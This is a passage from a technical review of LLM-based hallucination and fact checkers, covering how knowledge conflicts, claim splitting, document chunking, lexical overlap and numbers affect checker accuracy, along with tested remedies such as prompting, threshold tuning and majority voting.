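| Claude 2 | 11–13% | 9–20% | 9–11% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 54–63% | 80% | 34–42% |

RoBERTa-NLI is a small model with much less knowledge, yet it too gave many other verdicts. The masking probably left clues in some references, so the table overstates the effect of memorized knowledge. But these clues can't explain why Claude 2 did so much worse than the other two on the same references.

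Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models, most of them newer. They asked each model to judge a claim several times without evidence, and called the model confident if all its verdicts agreed. If the model had been wrong, they then gave it accurate evidence; if it had been right, they gave it deliberately altered evidence.

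| Model | Confidently wrong, corrected by accurate evidence | Confidently right, misled by altered evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 60% |

Accurate evidence corrected fewer than half of the confident mistakes in every model. It corrected 67% of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes when the model's verdicts had varied, so confident mistakes seem harder to correct, although the two groups contain different claims. A confident mistake causes a false alarm when the model labels a true claim false, and a missed hallucination when it labels a false claim true.

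Sun and colleagues count the last column as failure because they want true verdicts. A faithfulness checker should follow the reference even when the reference is wrong, so by that standard much of DeepSeek-V3's resistance to altered evidence would be a fault.

Stronger models seem better at following a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models grade answers to questions against a known correct answer. They then replaced the correct answer with a random one of the same type, such as another person's name, and told the models to grade by the replacement. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 49 points, but GPT-5's fell by less than 3. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 13 to 49 points, and the reasoning version lost 2 to 14.

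When the models graded answers against a replaced reference answer, they mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched it, which is a false alarm. The drop in performance almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the model's own knowledge, so a conflict with that knowledge was the likely cause. Worked examples, detailed instructions and prompts to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. However, grading a short answer is a different task from checking a claim against a document, and some of the replacements were absurd, such as giving someone who had never played football as the "correct" answer to a question about a goalkeeper.

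*Task Matters* (2025) suggests instead that the bias could grow in newer models, because conflicting text lowered GPT-5.2's scores more steeply than those of other models. But that drop occurred on a task that requires the model's own knowledge, whereas judging against a reference requires using the supplied text. The direct test of GPT-5 by Lee and colleagues is therefore better evidence.

None of these experiments varied claim size, but the strict rule magnifies this kind of mistake when claims are small, as seems to have happened with Claude 2.

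### True additions and missing details

A checker that relies on its own knowledge will tend to accept true statements that the source doesn't contain. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found this in four models from 2024, using their benchmark of summaries in which a checker describes each error in its own words. GPT-4o matched these descriptions with the annotated errors, and a comparison with human matching gave it a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. These are the F1 scores for finding individual errors:

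| Model | Plain prompt | With examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Split into atomic facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, 0.67, but it still missed a third of the known errors, and a third of the errors it reported were wrong. Splitting the summary scored lower on average than reasoning about the whole summary, mostly because of Gemini. Without Gemini, the averages are 0.59 for splitting and 0.61 for reasoning about the whole summary.

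For each of the four models, the researchers examined 150 errors that the model had missed. The most common kind for every model was a correct fact that wasn't in the source. For example, one source described a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's name, Ryugu. When people replaced such additions with false ones, the models caught 88.1% of them. The models would have caught some of the original additions on a second attempt anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

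Splitting the claim would put "Ryugu" in a claim of its own, but a checker could still accept it because the name is correct. Clearer instructions may help more, judging by the effect of a strict definition of hallucination on GPT-5.4.

The models' false alarms had other causes. In 100 false alarms from each model, the most common errors were failing to make an inference that the source supports and flagging omissions, even though the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. A checker given one claim at a time should be less likely to flag omissions, and splitting summaries into claims did raise average precision slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66, but it lowered recall from 0.57 to 0.48.

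### Judging a whole claim by one part

Magomere and colleagues found a recurring pattern in their system's mistakes. The extractor left a statement with several parts as one claim, and the checker accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. They give an example but don't report how often this occurred. To see how the mistake works, suppose a sentence says that Tarnow founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958 and directed it until 1979, but the founding year is wrong. The checker finds evidence that she founded the herbarium and left in 1979, and accepts the whole sentence.

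On BingChat's long responses, splitting into more claims came with more detected errors but also more false alarms. With Lu's learned policy, which produced fewer than two claims per response, the system wrongly rejected only 6% of the supported responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. With the trained extractor, which produced about 31 claims per response, the system caught 50% of the unsupported responses but wrongly rejected 39% of the supported ones. Balanced accuracy was only about 5 points higher with the extractor. The two systems also used different checkers.

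Magomere and colleagues think that small claims helped partly by improving the search for evidence, because a query about a whole response is less likely to find any against one false statement in it. But when they paired their extractor with ClearCheck, the checker rejected too many of these long responses, so splitting them had replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

A checker can also reject a mostly supported claim because of one minor detail. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (2025), Schopf, Vladika and colleagues report this error in SciHal, a competition to check claims from an AI research assistant against scientific abstracts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an F1 of 0.49 when it judged claims whole and 0.44 when prompted to split them first. After splitting, it often rejected a claim over a single unsupported detail,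 while the annotators accepted claims whose general meaning matched the source.

Whether those rejections were mistakes depends on how strict a checker should be. The labels were also a problem, because when a claim contained information missing from the abstract, annotators inconsistently chose "contradiction" or "unverifiable", even when they gave nearly the same reason. The test set contained only items on which an expert and a language model had initially disagreed, so it was much harder than ordinary text.

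### Long references cut into pieces

Many small checkers can process only a few hundred words at a time. The usual solution is to cut a long reference into pieces, check the claim against each one and keep the highest score. As with SummaC's sentence pairs, this can fail when a claim combines facts from different pieces.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) isolated the effect of splitting documents by testing Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read a long document whole, on both complete documents and 500-token pieces. Splitting made the model accept claims 6% less often on average. It caught more unsupported claims but wrongly flagged more supported ones.

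Godbole and Jia found that the changes were concentrated, as one would expect, in claims whose matching word pairs were spread over several pieces. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims changed from supported to unsupported. On all 11, fewer than 5% changed in the other direction.

Splitting claims should reduce these false alarms, because one piece of the source text is more likely to contain all the support for a single fact. The problem can be severe with large claims, as when AlignScore rejected nearly every BingChat response that it checked whole. Splitting can't help if a single fact depends on two distant passages, such as a person's age at an event, when one passage gives the birth year and another gives the event's date.

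A model that reads the whole reference avoids this problem, but long references cause other problems. In the masking test, GPT-4 correctly answered "unverifiable" much less often with retrieved passages than with a single supplied document. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may rely more on its own knowledge when the reference is very long.

### Similar words, numbers, dates and negation

A claim's word overlap with the reference document also influences checkers. Godbole and Jia measured this overlap as the share of each claim's word pairs that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also wrongly flagged many supported claims that used different words. A model that copies heavily and changes one detail may therefore look more accurate than a model that paraphrases correctly.

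Smaller claims might make one-word changes easier to detect. A ten-word sentence has nine pairs of adjacent words, and changing one word in the middle affects two of them, so 78% still match. After the same change in a four-word claim, one of the three pairs still matches. Godbole and Jia didn't test this, and splitting sentences into smaller claims gave the MiniCheck models little or no improvement on a version of the same benchmark.

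Numbers are a common source of close but misleading matches. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of 15,514 claims from fact-checking sites, discusses the claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence contains both numbers, but there the increase applies to only 8 million households, a small share of those with lower and middle incomes. The claim is therefore false even though its figures match. An extractor that reduced it to "the plan includes an average tax increase of $794" would hide the error.

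The best system that V and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of 58.3 when classifying numerical claims as true, false or conflicting. Models already trained on numerical text beat general ones by up to 11.8%, and small models fine-tuned on the numerical claims beat GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are now old, but they suggest that training on numerical claims can matter more than model size.

Magomere and colleagues found that their checker sometimes accepted outdated or ambiguous evidence, which caused it to miss hallucinations. Sun and colleagues gave seven models evidence about news from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training had ended. The models were generally more willing to accept new information than to give up a mistaken belief they held confidently.

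There is less evidence on negation. In SciHal's second task, systems had to identify the type of error, with separate labels for wrong numbers, wrong names and opposite meanings. Schopf and colleagues came second with an F1 of 0.50 over eight labels, but this combined score doesn't show whether opposite meanings were harder to find than other errors. An extractor can also create problems with negation, as one did with the false claim about who founded the World Bank.

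### Uneven errors across systems

Researchers often use a checker to decide which of several models hallucinates least. An imperfect checker might still rank the models correctly if it made the same mistakes on every model's text. Godbole and Jia tested whether five checkers did this, using 14 datasets of human-labelled claims, most of them single sentences.

The two best checkers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but often flagged different claims. The intersection over union of their flagged claims was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. If each checker flagged 100 claims, an intersection over union of 50% would mean that about 67 of those claims were flagged by both.

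Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy also tended towards opposite mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, these rates were nearly reversed.

These tendencies distort estimates of how often a system hallucinates. On summaries of media interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by as much as 12.9 points for one system. Under the strict rule, it underestimated the share of faulty summaries by as much as 29.8 points. A summary with a single false claim counts as clean if the checker misses that claim, so moderate errors on sentences became large errors on whole summaries. Two of the other checkers overestimated the error rates on the same text.

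The bias can also favour one group of models. On recent news from RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and of larger ones by 0.8. This made the measured gap between the two groups 6.5 points wider than in the human labels.

On the eight datasets with text from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. The checkers either reported a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that existed. They never ranked a clearly worse system above a clearly better one. Most of the pairs were too close to separate using the human labels.

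### Remedies that researchers have tested

Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how well a model detects errors. In the benchmark by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, adding worked examples raised average F1 from 0.46 to 0.54, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.60. F1 fell back to 0.54 when the prompt first asked whether a summary contained any error and requested a list only if the answer was yes. The models answered "no" too often, and recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42.

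The same models also judged whole summaries better when they had to list the errors and the researchers counted any summary with a listed error as faulty. Asking for specific errors may make a model check the text more thoroughly. Developers who need only one verdict per response could therefore benefit from asking for individual errors, without splitting the text beforehand.

For estimating how often a system hallucinates, Godbole and Jia adjusted the score above which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts a claim. They chose this threshold using labelled claims from one system and tested it on the other five. The table gives the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points:

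| RAGTruth text | Usual threshold | Tuned to match the hallucination rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse. When unsupported claims are rare, balanced accuracy can favour a threshold that raises many false alarms. Tuning the threshold to match the hallucination rate worked well for comparing systems, but this only equalizes the number of false alarms and misses, so individual flags may be no more reliable.

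In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), more computation helped less than one might expect. The researchers gave open models the same evidence for 300 real-world claims, mixed with passages about other claims. They tested single models, majority votes and a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim and a program confirms that the quotations are real. An auditor model then judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. The system uses a fixed rule to turn the accepted quotations into a verdict, and abstains if there are none.

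| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 3,824 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, majority of five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of Qwen3.5 9B models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 |

Checking each claim five times, with the evidence in different orders, produced ten more correct verdicts but took about five times the computation. The 27-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, although that was the correct label for only 45 claims in the set. It recognized 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller model. A system that flags every claim the model didn't judge to be supported would therefore have wrongly flagged about 58% of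 the supported claims with the larger model and 31% with the smaller one. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

Abstention made the remaining verdicts only slightly more reliable. The Tribunal was right on 78% of the claims it decided, compared with 75% of those a single reading decided. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single reading had judged correctly. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, the procedures they tested still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims instead of abstaining, perhaps from memory or from a passage that happened to be relevant.

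Combining different models has had modest results too. In SciHal, a majority vote among three fine-tuned checkers reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the best single checker. Schopf and colleagues chose the three partly because they had done well on the same test items, so the gain on new text may be smaller. In the Tribunal, replacing a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family didn't make the verdicts more reliable, as they were correct 79% of the time with Qwen and 77% with Gemma.

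People can review the claims on which checkers disagree, but there may be many of them. On the five datasets where Godbole and Jia found the least overlap, the two best checkers both flagged fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. Such reviews can still be worthwhile, since Seo and colleagues used a similar method to find the wrong labels they corrected for ClearFacts.

Reviewing only the claims on which checkers disagree misses any mistakes they all share. The five readings by Qwen3.5 9B agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, which would have left 100 for a person to review. But the majority verdict was wrong on 104 claims, so at least four of its mistakes were unanimous and the reviewer would not have seen them.
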